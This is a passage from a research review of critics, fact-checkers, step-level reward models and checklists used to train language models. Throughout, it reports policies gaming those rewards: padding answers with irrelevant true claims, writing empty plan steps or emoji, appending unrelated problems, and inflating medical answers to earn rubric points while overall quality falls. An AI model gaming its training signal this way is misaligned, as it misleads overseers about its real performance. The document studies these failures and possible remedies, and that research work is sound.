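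$$\text{gap}=\mathbb{E}\big[Q(y_{\text{verdict}})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[Q(y_{\text{critique}})\big],$$

where *Q* is the quality of the chosen answer.

For example, suppose that one of two summaries makes an innocent character sound guilty without stating anything false. The model gives that summary an 80% chance of having a flaw and the other a 30% chance, but its critiques mention only a minor omission in each. Someone using the probabilities would pick the fair summary, while the critiques alone would give them no reason to prefer either.

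The gap was positive for summaries, where it stayed about the same as models got larger, and for a logic puzzle. It was negative for adding six-digit numbers and for a reading-comprehension quiz. The critique method has an advantage that can make the gap negative, because the critic can raise complaints it isn't sure about and the person or program checking them will reject the bad ones.

Some of the gap on summaries may be unrelated to flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model could recognise the writing style of a labeller whose answers are often poor. But they expect the gap to be harder to close on difficult, realistic tasks, and acknowledge that their approach doesn't address problems a model can't put into words.

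Misleading framing is probably a flaw that a critic can detect but not describe, since there is no false sentence to point to. The gap is a single number covering every kind of flaw, so it can't confirm this.

### Do critics improve as fast as the answers?

Saunders and colleagues compared five models of different strengths. Labellers found nothing to criticise in under 15% of the weakest model's answers and in over 30% of the strongest model's. Even when people had found a flaw in an answer, critics were less likely to write a helpful critique if the answer came from a stronger model.

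However, as models got stronger, their ability to critique improved faster than their answers became harder to critique. When each model criticised its own answers, the stronger models' critiques were helpful more often. This is encouraging for developers who plan to upgrade the critic whenever they upgrade the policy.

Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to consider this result fundamental, and the trend was less clear on their artificial tasks. They also didn't know whether it would hold if reinforcement learning were used to train both the answering model and the critiquing model. Their models had learned only by imitating people's answers and critiques, so nothing had yet pushed the answers towards flaws that the critic tends to miss, as training against a critic might.

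### CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues trained their code critic, CriticGPT, with reinforcement learning, which required people to rate its critiques. Rating critiques is hard when nobody knows what is wrong with the code, so the team had contractors insert bugs deliberately.

To train CriticGPT, a contractor added a subtle bug to code written by ChatGPT and described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractor also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT was trained against that reward model. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

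CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did. The best-known figure from this work is a 63% preference rate on naturally occurring errors, but the two published accounts differ on what was compared. People preferred model-written critiques to human ones according to the paper's abstract, and CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's according to OpenAI's announcement. Either way, the figure measures which critiques people preferred, not what share of the bugs a critic found.

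McAleese and colleagues also tried the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated flawless. Most of these tasks didn't involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a reviewer who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of these answers. The comparison somewhat favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers where it reported a problem. Even so, the result shows that critics can find serious problems that people miss.

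CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more false alarms. The researchers could adjust this balance but didn't know which setting would be best for training a policy. Contractors working with CriticGPT invented fewer problems than it did alone.

False alarms could encourage omissions, because a fuller answer gives the critic more to object to. Suppose a critic wrongly flags 2% of sound sentences, independently of one another. A flawless ten-sentence answer then has an 18% chance of drawing at least one false objection, and a flawless forty-sentence answer has a 55% chance. A policy trained against this critic could earn more reward by writing less, even if it never made a mistake.

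The way contractors inserted bugs also limits what the experiment can show about non-local flaws. A contractor can change a condition or delete a safety check in one edit, but may have to rewrite a sensible program to give it a misguided design. The programs were usually short and never spanned several files, so they had little overall design to get wrong.

McAleese and colleagues only assumed that catching more bugs leads to a better policy. They noted that it might not, because critics can remove some human biases from the training data but introduce others, and consistent biases may make the trained policy worse. A tendency to overlook omissions would be one such bias, as in the invented example of full and evasive answers.

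### Recent critics and their answer keys

From 2025, several groups trained critics by measuring whether their advice worked. In *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a fixed model answers maths questions and a separate critic comments on the answers. The model then uses the comments to revise each answer, and a program compares the revision with an answer key.

Rewarding the critic only for correct revisions tended to make it encourage the model to keep its answers, right or wrong. A reward that gave most credit for turning wrong answers into right ones led the critic to push the model into changing correct answers. Xi and colleagues therefore trained the critic first to judge answers correctly, and then to give useful advice without losing that ability. On a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model got 45.7% right without a critic and 58.4% with this one.

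*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a gap between judging and advising similar to the one in summaries. A critic trained to imitate good critiques of maths solutions gave verdicts that were 80.6% accurate on answers to a hard competition, but its advice raised the share of problems solved only from 14.4% to 15.0%. Many of its correct verdicts rested on flawed reasoning, and its suggestions were often too vague to use. Its accuracy may also be less impressive than it looks, because if the test used a random sample of the model's answers, a critic that called every answer wrong would have been right about 86% of the time. When Tang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward successful revisions as well as correct verdicts, the share of problems solved rose to 21.2%.

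These are real improvements, but they can't show whether critics catch omissions or misleading framing. The answer to a competition problem is typically a number, which can be wrong but can't leave out an important consideration or give a reader the wrong impression. The explanation before it could do both without affecting the score. Tang and colleagues list the focus on maths and logic among their study's limitations.

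The same problem affects critics of computer code. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a model to judge the work of coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks over many steps. The model scores +1 if its yes-or-no verdict matches the result of automated tests and −1 if it doesn't. It therefore loses a point for rejecting code that passes every test but will be hard to maintain.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) went further and trained the policy itself. A weaker model criticises a stronger model's answer, and the stronger model revises it. The method keeps a critique only if it is relevant and useful and the revised answer is correct. The stronger model then learns to answer as if it had seen the critique, even when it hasn't.

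On a test of how well models follow instructions that a program can check, the stronger model's average score rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 multiple-choice science questions, given to a separate pair of models, the stronger model's score rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

The critiques in this study could address more than local errors. Jin and colleagues' examples include pointing out a missing condition or incomplete reasoning. But the policy learns from such a critique only if the revision is correct. If a critic points out a real omission that doesn't affect correctness, the critique may pass the filter because the answer was right anyway, but the filter doesn't check whether the revision fixed the omission, and the test scores wouldn't show it either.

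Another proposal is to have critics review each other. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judging a critique is easier than judging the original work. On school-leaving maths questions, people working alone were right 66% of the time. Accuracy rose to 83% when they read two other people's answers first, and to 91% when they also read two critiques of those answers. A majority vote among five independent answers, which took similar effort, was right 82% of the time.

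The AI models in the study mostly failed to benefit from critiques of critiques. They also seemed to have trouble with shared mistakes. Qwen2.5 14B gave the right answer 98.4% of the time after reviewing two correct answers, 55.5% after reviewing one correct and one incorrect answer, and 1.1% after reviewing two incorrect answers. All the questions had known correct answers, so the study didn't measure omissions, and newer models may do better. But a critic that mostly follows the answers it is given is unlikely to notice something they all leave out.

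Methods that depend on answer keys may not carry over to open-ended work. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) acknowledges this about its own method, which relies on human critiques or verifiable answers. Xi and colleagues ran one experiment without an answer key, on summaries of news articles. The average score a reward model gave the summaries rose from 19.7 without a critic to 20.8 with a trained one. But the same reward model had provided the critic's training signal, so it wasn't a held-out evaluator. If its scores didn't account for missing facts, neither the training nor the test would have detected them.

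*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains a critic on creative writing and research reports, which have no answer key. The critic is rewarded for how useful its critique is to the particular model that has to act on it. That model then trains on the revisions, and the critic adapts as the model improves. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained this way outperformed gpt-oss-120B, a much larger model that had not been trained this way. So developers can train useful critics for open-ended work. But one critic can outperform another while both miss the same omissions, and only a separate count of what the reports left out would reveal that.

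## What happens when every claim or step is checked on its own?

A fact-checker that reads an answer claim by claim can report that a date is wrong, but it doesn't assess whether the date was worth mentioning. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Meta used such a checker as a training reward. They measured how accurate the answers became and, separately, how well the answers addressed the question.

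### Turning a fact-checker into a reward

The checker, VeriScore, uses a language model to split the answer into short claims that are each true or false on their own. A program runs a Google search for each claim, and a language model then decides whether the results support it. The original version took about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running the stages in parallel.

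They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, in two stages. The model first learned to reason in writing before answering, by imitating its own most accurate attempts. For each of about 3,000 questions it wrote ten answers, and the researchers kept the one with the highest share of supported claims. Reinforcement learning on about 4,000 further questions followed, with the reward

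$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbf{1}[\text{answer beats reference}],$$

where *T* is the number of claims in the answer and *F* the number that the search results support. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

The first term is precision, the share of claims with support. Adding 1 to the denominator avoids division by zero, but it also penalises very short answers. A single true claim scores 0.5, while fifty score 0.98. The second term rewards detail, with each extra fact adding less than the one before.

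The third term rewards relevance. A judge model writes its own answer to the question, then compares the policy's answer with one from the original model. The policy receives μ if the judge prefers the policy's answer. This is the only term that scores the answer as a whole.

Chen and colleagues removed terms by setting λ or μ to zero, to see what each one did. They then had GPT-4o choose the more helpful of two answers, one from the trained model and one from the original. GPT-4o was a held-out evaluator, although the relevance term uses a weaker model to judge much the same thing. The figures are averages over six benchmarks, and μ was 0.1 wherever the relevance term was included.

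| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Wins against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

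Rewarding precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points and more than halved the number of unsupported claims, but the trained model won only 43.5% of comparisons. Adding a reward for detail improved precision and detail again but lowered the win rate to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues examined the answers and found that general statements, which were correct but less relevant to the question, had inflated the precision and detail scores.

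When relevance replaced detail in the reward, the model won 54.4% of comparisons. Its precision was only 1.6 points lower than when precision alone was rewarded, and its answers averaged one fewer supported claim. A fact-checker would score the two policies almost the same, but their win rates differ by 11 points.

The detail term was tiny at λ = 0.01, since going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, so some of the fall in win rate from 43.5% to 36.9% may be chance variation between training runs. But when the reward included relevance, raising λ from 0 to 0.01 and then to 0.1 also lowered the win rate each time.

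### Who is Leon Wildes?

When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" in an early experiment, the model replied that Wildes is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were "not readily available", and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. A good answer would have mentioned that Wildes defended John Lennon against deportation in the 1970s.

The precision term rewards this kind of answer. An answer that makes ten true and ten false claims about Wildes scores 10/21, or 0.48. Adding twenty safe statements about immigration law raises the score to 30/41, or 0.73, without correcting any errors. If the policy keeps those twenty statements but drops everything about Wildes except his profession, the score rises to 21/22, or 0.95.

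The only non-local flaw in this answer is the missing account of Wildes's career. A critic given the question could quote each sentence about immigration law and object that it is irrelevant. VeriScore missed this padding because it wasn't designed to check relevance.

### Shorter answers or less relevant ones?

Chen and colleagues warn that a policy trained only on factual accuracy learns to write much shorter and less detailed answers, because one correct fact is easier to produce than fifty. But in their precision-only run, the total number of claims fell only from about 46 to 40 per answer, and the number of supported claims rose.

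The extra 1 in the denominator may explain some of this. An answer with three true claims and no false ones scores 0.75, barely more than the 0.73 for one with thirty true claims and ten false ones, so shortening an answer that far gains little. Adding a claim that is almost certainly true nearly always raises the score.

Answers did become sparser in the imitation stage, which selected them by their share of supported claims. The number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5, though the new format taught in this stage may have contributed. GPT-4o, as judge, still chose the sparser answers 51% of the time. By this judge's standard, omitting a quarter of the supported claims hurt answers less than adding irrelevant facts did.

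Another of their experiments kept answer length nearly constant. It used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The better answer in each pair was the more precise one, and the two differed in length by at most about 10%. Precision reached 67.8%, but the win rate fell to 37.8%. Preventing the policy from learning to write less did not protect answer quality.

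These results give the growth claim some support. GPT-4o still tended to prefer the original model's answers, even though they contained about twice as many unsupported claims as the precision-only policy's, so training had probably made the policy's answers worse in some other way. Chen and colleagues identify relevance as the problem, but they didn't count irrelevant statements or omissions before and after training. The composition claim is also likely to hold, since unsupported claims became rarer while relevance suffered.

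The evidence for net harm is weaker. Chen and colleagues say that even the best language models struggle to judge the factual accuracy of long answers, so GPT-4o may have overlooked many of the original model's errors. A reader who needed accurate information might reasonably prefer the answers that GPT-4o rejected.

### Rewarding the facts an answer should contain

One remedy for a checker that misses omissions is to give it a list of facts to expect. To build such a list for each question, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, had the original model answer the question eight times. They split the answers into claims, checked these against Wikipedia, and kept the supported ones, leaving out duplicates and minor points.

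During training, a model marks whether the answer states each fact on the list correctly, contradicts it or omits it. The recall reward is the share of listed facts stated correctly, so omissions lower it. A second reward measures accuracy on the listed facts that the answer mentions. A separate truthfulness model scores every claim in the answer, whether or not it is on the list.

Li and colleagues tried different weightings on the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-14B. Rewarding truthfulness without the list produced the shrinkage that Chen and colleagues had warned about. On LongWiki, a benchmark built from Wikipedia articles, precision rose from 0.44 to 0.72, but recall fell from 0.66 to 0.37. Recall hardly changed on two other benchmarks, but the trained model won only 37% of comparisons with the original on LongFact and 15% on Factory.

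Rewarding only the facts on the list had the opposite effect. The trained model won 95% and 82% of comparisons, but its precision fell slightly on all three benchmarks. The best mix weighted truthfulness and the list equally. It raised precision on LongWiki to 0.55 without reducing recall, and the model won 95% and 66% of comparisons. The opponent was a pretrained model that had seen only ten example answers, so it was probably easier to beat than a finished assistant.

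Li and colleagues also succeeded with a cruder remedy, which was to reward the model for the number of claims it made. They started with a different version of the model that wrote sparser answers. After training with a claim-by-claim checker, it won about 30% of comparisons on each benchmark. Adding this reward raised the win rates to 70% and 62%. Chen and colleagues' detail term had lowered the win rate, perhaps because their answers already contained plenty of facts and the extra ones were mostly padding. Whether rewarding more facts helps may depend on how much a model leaves out to begin with.

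Li and colleagues' list contains only facts that the original model produced in at least one of its eight attempts, so training won't penalise the absence of an important fact that all eight left out. The method can therefore stop a policy's answers from becoming less complete than the original model's, but it can't identify what the original model misses.

### Correct steps that lead nowhere

In mathematics, an answer key can show whether a policy has become worse overall, without relying on a judge's preferences. A process reward model is the equivalent of a claim-by-claim checker, scoring each step of a solution for how likely it is to be correct. These models are useful for picking the best of several finished solutions, but using them as a training reward can fail badly.

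Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that solved 24.9% of the problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition questions. Rewarding it only for correct answers raised this to 30.6%. When they added scores for each step to the reward, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training questions and kept falling after that.

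A correct answer was worth 5 points and each step up to 1, so six steps that scored 0.9 were worth more than solving the problem. In one example, the task was to find the tenth term of a sequence. The policy wrote "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula", each of which scored above 0.95, but never gave a formula. It went on to write steps of a single word or emoji, which still scored between 0.12 and 0.20. Because no score was negative, every extra step raised the total, which reached 146.

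*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that learned to plan solutions without solving anything, which resembles evasion. The process reward model could give negative scores. Planning steps scored well, but steps that carried out the plan sometimes contained errors and lost reward. Training collapsed at the 25th update, and by the 80th the average score on five benchmarks was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training.

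This is the clearest evidence so far for both the growth and net-harm claims. Every step of a plan can be correct even if the plan never reaches a solution, and measured against the answer key, the policy had become worse than the model it started from. This closely resembles the invented case of full and evasive answers. But the models were small, and adding up step scores made the problem much worse.

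### Every way of combining scores has a loophole

Take an invented solution with nine good steps, which each score 0.9, and one wrong step, which scores 0.2. The policy could add ten trivial steps that also score 0.9, or it could stop after its first step. How much it gains depends on how the reward combines the scores:

| | Sum | Share of steps judged correct | Lowest score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
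| Original solution | 8.3 | 90% | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| With ten trivial steps added | 17.3 | 95% | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| First step only | 0.9 | 100% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

When each step is scored separately, adding up the scores rewards padding. Using the lowest score or the product of the scores removes that incentive but rewards stopping before anything can go wrong. Using the share of correct steps rewards both padding and stopping early.

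Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, saw the policy both split and merge steps, depending on how the steps were rewarded. When 40% of the reward came from the share of steps judged correct, the policy split simple operations into many small steps. One solution grew from 19 steps early in training to 39 later, with additions spread over several lines. Another reward divided each step's score by the number of steps, and the policy responded by putting its whole solution into a single step.

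A third trick resembles the answer about Leon Wildes. Unless the reward enforced a strict format, the policy attempted the problem and then added an unrelated problem that it could solve. The reward model gave these answers full marks, while benchmark accuracy fell to nearly zero. The same thing happened with a reward model that judged only the final answer, so checking individual steps wasn't the cause.

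The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites other studies in which policies wrote many unnecessary steps, or extremely few, without becoming more accurate. The problem also occurs outside mathematics. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained an agent to edit videos, partly by rewarding good intermediate steps such as inspecting the footage. Late in training, the agent kept gathering evidence but often stopped before producing a final result.

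Critics can learn to pad their work too. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* describes a critic that earned reward for making the same points as human critics. When the reward depended only on how many of those points it covered, the critic wrote far too many critiques. After the researchers also rewarded accuracy, the critic eventually began repeating the same critique.

### Making step scores safe to train on

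Penalising length proved an unreliable way to prevent padding. Gao, Xu and colleagues built artificial solutions that repeated themselves and found that these could still receive a higher reward than the correct solution, even with a length penalty. They had more success with two changes that limit the reward that steps can receive.

Their first change, which they call Clip, gives every step that scores above a threshold a reward of zero and every other step a negative reward. An extra step can then lose reward but never gain any. Their second change, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score, and the last step gets nothing. Over a solution of *K* steps, the rewards add up to

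$$(r_1-r_2)+(r_2-r_3)+\dots+(r_{K-2}-r_{K-1})+r_{K-1}=r_1,$$

so the total doesn't depend on how many steps follow the first. With both changes, accuracy on MATH was 31.4%, compared with 30.6% from rewarding correct answers alone. The changes prevented the collapse, but the step scores then added little.

Cheng and colleagues judged each solution by its worst step instead. With this reward, their model averaged 49.3% on the five benchmarks, compared with 48.3% when they rewarded only correct answers. But every run that relied on step scores alone eventually failed. From about the 270th update, the policy output "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model read each solution from left to right, so the high score it gave a harmless opening couldn't reflect the fact that nothing followed.

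Giving the training program the correct answers to a tenth of the problems prevented this and raised the average to 53.3%. But the remedy has limits. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight on step scores while training another model, the answer checker began accepting long, repetitive solutions, and training collapsed within five updates.

Written advice has no answer key, so the nearest substitute is to compare whole answers, as Chen and colleagues did with their relevance term. Models can game such comparisons too. For example, invented usage policies fooled two AI judges.

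Rahman and colleagues ran reinforcement learning without an answer key. Their reward model judged every step and explained each judgment, but only its final verdict on the whole solution counted toward the reward. With a strict format to stop the policy from appending other problems, the trained model averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training with an answer key. Checking every step therefore did no harm here, and even helped, because the policy couldn't earn more reward by writing more steps.

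Step scores can also serve as a fallback. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) used them only on problems where every attempt had failed, since the answer key gives all failed attempts the same score, and used only the answer key on the rest. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 41.6% of a set of 500 MATH problems, compared with 39.8% when trained on answers alone and 14.2% when the product of the step scores replaced the answer key. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that replacement lowered the score by less than one point, so the damage may depend heavily on model size.

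Agrawal and colleagues also scored the solutions with a second process reward model that was not used in training. On a set of especially hard problems, the policy trained only on step scores scored 0.51 with its own reward model and 0.03 with the second one. The policy trained with the fallback scored 0.20 and 0.14. Both policies solved fewer than 2% of these problems, so grading against an answer key would have shown almost no difference between them. The second model's scores showed that the policy trained only on step scores had mostly learned to score well with its own reward model.

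For the video-editing agent, the researchers reduced the weight on intermediate steps to zero between the 20th and 30th updates. The agent scored 0.568 on the first three task types, about the same as the 0.559 it reached when only the final result counted. The early guidance also encouraged the agent to reason at greater length and reflect more often than when the weight stayed fixed.

A stricter approach lets step checks remove reward but never add it, so a model earns nothing for padding or for a plan without a solution. In one experiment, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) gave credit for a correct answer only if the reasoning also passed verification. Including step checks in the reward raised accuracy by 4–5% on problems more complex than those the model had learned from, and this strict version brought further gains.

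## What happens when a model is trained on a checklist?

A checklist can penalise an answer for leaving something out, which a claim-by-claim fact-checker can't do. Training on checklists should therefore reduce omissions, and in two experiments from 2026 it made medical answers more complete. But the answers got worse in other ways while their scores rose.

### Two ways to earn undeserved points

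Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric from RubricHub, a collection of criteria written by language models. The reward was the share of the rubric's points that a verifier awarded.

A policy can earn undeserved points in two ways. The verifier may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the answer may meet the criteria but be poor in ways the rubric doesn't cover. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues trained one policy with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. The panel never supplied reward, so it was a held-out evaluator.

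Before training, the strong verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria. The weak one agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its mistakes were in the policy's favour. The panel's members were also fallible, scoring 79 to 81 on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with human experts. On the same scale, the strong verifier scored 80 and the weak one about 75.

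### How many of the new points are real?

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues listed the criteria that the training verifier had newly credited since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$E_t=\frac{\sum_{c\in A_t\cap B_t} w_c}{\sum_{c\in A_t} w_c}$$

Here *A_t* is the set of criteria, across all prompts, that the verifier has newly credited at check *t*, *B_t* is the subset of those that the whole panel rejects, and *w_c* is the weight of criterion *c*. If the new credits are worth 200 points and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 78 of those points, the rate is 39%.

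With the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong one, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upward. The rate again rose by about 25 points when Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-verifier medical run with larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

A rate of 65% means that 65% of the new credits were undeserved, not 65% of all the policy's points. Some increase in the rate is expected, because once a policy has learned the criteria it can really satisfy, the verifier's mistakes are the main source of further points.

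However, the policy trained with the weak verifier eventually got worse on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

### The same mistakes, only more of them

If training pushes a policy towards whatever its evaluator overlooks most, the mix of undeserved credits should change as training goes on. Mahmoud and colleagues found that it hardly did. They had a language model explain why the verifier was wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and another sort the explanations into three groups:

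- **Partial (36.0%):** the criterion asks for several things and the answer supplies only some of them.
- **Implicit (34.6%):** the verifier reads something into the answer that the answer never states.
- **Imprecise (29.4%):** the answer mentions a related idea, or just the right topic, instead of the specific point.

These shares barely changed during training. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. As with the leaky tests for computer code, training mostly produced more of the kinds of errors that were already there.

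This is evidence against a shift among the verifier's mistakes. It is weaker evidence about the flaws in the answers as a whole, because the count leaves out any flaw that no criterion mentions. It also shows that a verifier won't always enforce a written criterion. In the first two groups, which make up 71% of cases, the answer omits something the criterion requires and gets the points anyway.

### A cheaper warning sign

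Asking three frontier models about every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a check that needs only the policy. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each prompt. They then compute how likely the policy would be to write those answers with and without the rubric. The self-internalization gap is

$$\Delta=\text{average of }\big[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o)-\ell^{\text{cond}}(o)\big],$$

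where *o* is one of these answers and ℓ is the average log-probability of its tokens (words or pieces of words), given either the prompt alone or the prompt with the rubric. The gap is normally negative, because seeing the rubric makes such answers more likely. As it approaches zero, the policy is learning to write unaided what it would write if it could see the rubric.

Within each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped improving around when the panel's scores peaked, while the verifier's own scores kept rising almost to the end. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training.

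However, the gap can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because it measures progress towards answers written to satisfy that rubric. In the strong-verifier medical run, the gap kept improving until training ended, but judges who didn't see the rubric thought the run had made the answers worse.

### More complete, but worse overall

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final policy from that run with the original model on 500 prompts. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without them. Mistakes by the training verifier can't explain this reversal, because the panel also favoured the trained policy when it applied the rubrics.

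The rubric-free judges also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions:

| | Original | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. Overall quality fell more than twice as much with the weak verifier, so better verification helped but didn't prevent the decline. On HealthBench questions, overall quality fell much less, by 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy per setting, so they couldn't tell how much these figures would vary between runs.

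### Things to include and things to avoid

They attribute this to rubrics mostly rewarding answers for including things. Presence-based criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as three symptoms or advice to see a doctor, while absence-based criteria reward it for avoiding something, such as medical errors or invented eligibility rules. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, presence-based ones carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%. It is much easier for a rubric writer to list the facts a good answer contains than every way an answer could ramble or mislead.

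During training, the share of presence-based criteria that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers, which a model can satisfy with a stock sentence. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Training on a checklist can shift flaws in the opposite direction from training against a fact-checker, which encourages a model to make safe statements or say less. When a rubric lists things to include, an extra paragraph might earn points and rarely loses any, so omissions become rarer while padding and false details become more common.

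This supports the growth claim for padding and irrelevance, which are flaws of the answer as a whole, but not for omissions. False details, which are local flaws, also increased. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't count local and non-local flaws, so the composition claim is untested here.

The extra errors seem to come from making more claims rather than from lower accuracy. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims, but not a higher percentage of incorrect claims. If 5% of claims are wrong, an answer with 20 claims has one error on average and an answer with 60 has three.

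The rubric-free judges behind the 78.4% figure were told to grade factual correctness by the number of errors, not the error rate, and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. Many patients would agree with that preference, but other instructions could change the figure.

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger reversal with the same starting model and medical data but a different verifier. GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred the trained model in only 3.1% of comparisons. Answers had grown from about 2,400 characters to 9,200. When a user asked whether allergies cause coughing, the trained model answered, wished the user well, signed off as "Qwen", and then began another answer to the same question, repeating this several times.

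Ryu and colleagues gave their judge the same instructions as Mahmoud and colleagues' judges, but also tried a different set on several policies trained with modified rewards. Under the second set, one policy's win rate against the original model rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. They didn't report this second test for the ordinary checklist reward, so it's unclear how much of the reversal would remain.

Training on rubrics doesn't always make answers longer. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), health answers averaged 364 tokens after training with the paper's rubrics, down from 683 for the original model. *Health-SCORE* cautions that short answers can still involve shortcuts.

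### How easy points make up for a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) puts most of the blame on how rubrics add up points. The study trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medical questions from RubricHub and tested it on HealthBench using two scores. Rubric coverage uses criteria written for each question, the kind that training rewards. Appropriateness uses a separate set of criteria from practising clinicians, which training never used. One example is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded both.

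Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Anyone who measured only coverage would have reported an improvement. When the researchers repeated the runs and tested the model during training, appropriateness had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 after the first 50 of 300 steps.

One test prompt was "My baby has a fever." The trained model wrote a 10,890-character answer that failed both of the physicians' criteria for this case. One criterion requires suitably urgent advice that isn't alarmist and doesn't bury the emergency referral in text. The other requires the answer to ask for the missing facts that determine whether the baby needs emergency care, or to cover the likely situations.

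When a checklist score is a sum, easy items can make up for missing the most important one. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for saying when a feverish baby needs urgent care, and 5 points for each of eight easier items, such as offering fluids. An answer that gets the urgent-care decision wrong but includes everything else scores 40 out of 50. An answer that gets the decision right and includes only two easier items scores 20. A model that often gets the decision wrong can therefore earn more by adding easy items than by improving its judgment.

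Before training anything, the researchers looked for this incentive in the real reward. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed, on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming a relevant item without explaining it added 7.3 points. Recommending a needless, risky test changed the reward by only 0.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. A policy could therefore drop its key advice, name one more relevant item, and score higher.

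### Criteria that must hold together

The paper's remedy, called ProRubric, sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group:

$$R=\frac{1}{W}\sum_{g} W_g\prod_{c\in g} q_c.$$

*q_c* is 1 if the answer complies with criterion *c*, which for a negative criterion means avoiding the behaviour it describes. *W_g* is the sum of the absolute weights of the criteria in group *g*, and *W* is the total for all groups. In the earlier mathematics example, multiplying the scores of solution steps rewarded a policy for stopping early. A policy can't gain that way here because the number of criteria is fixed.

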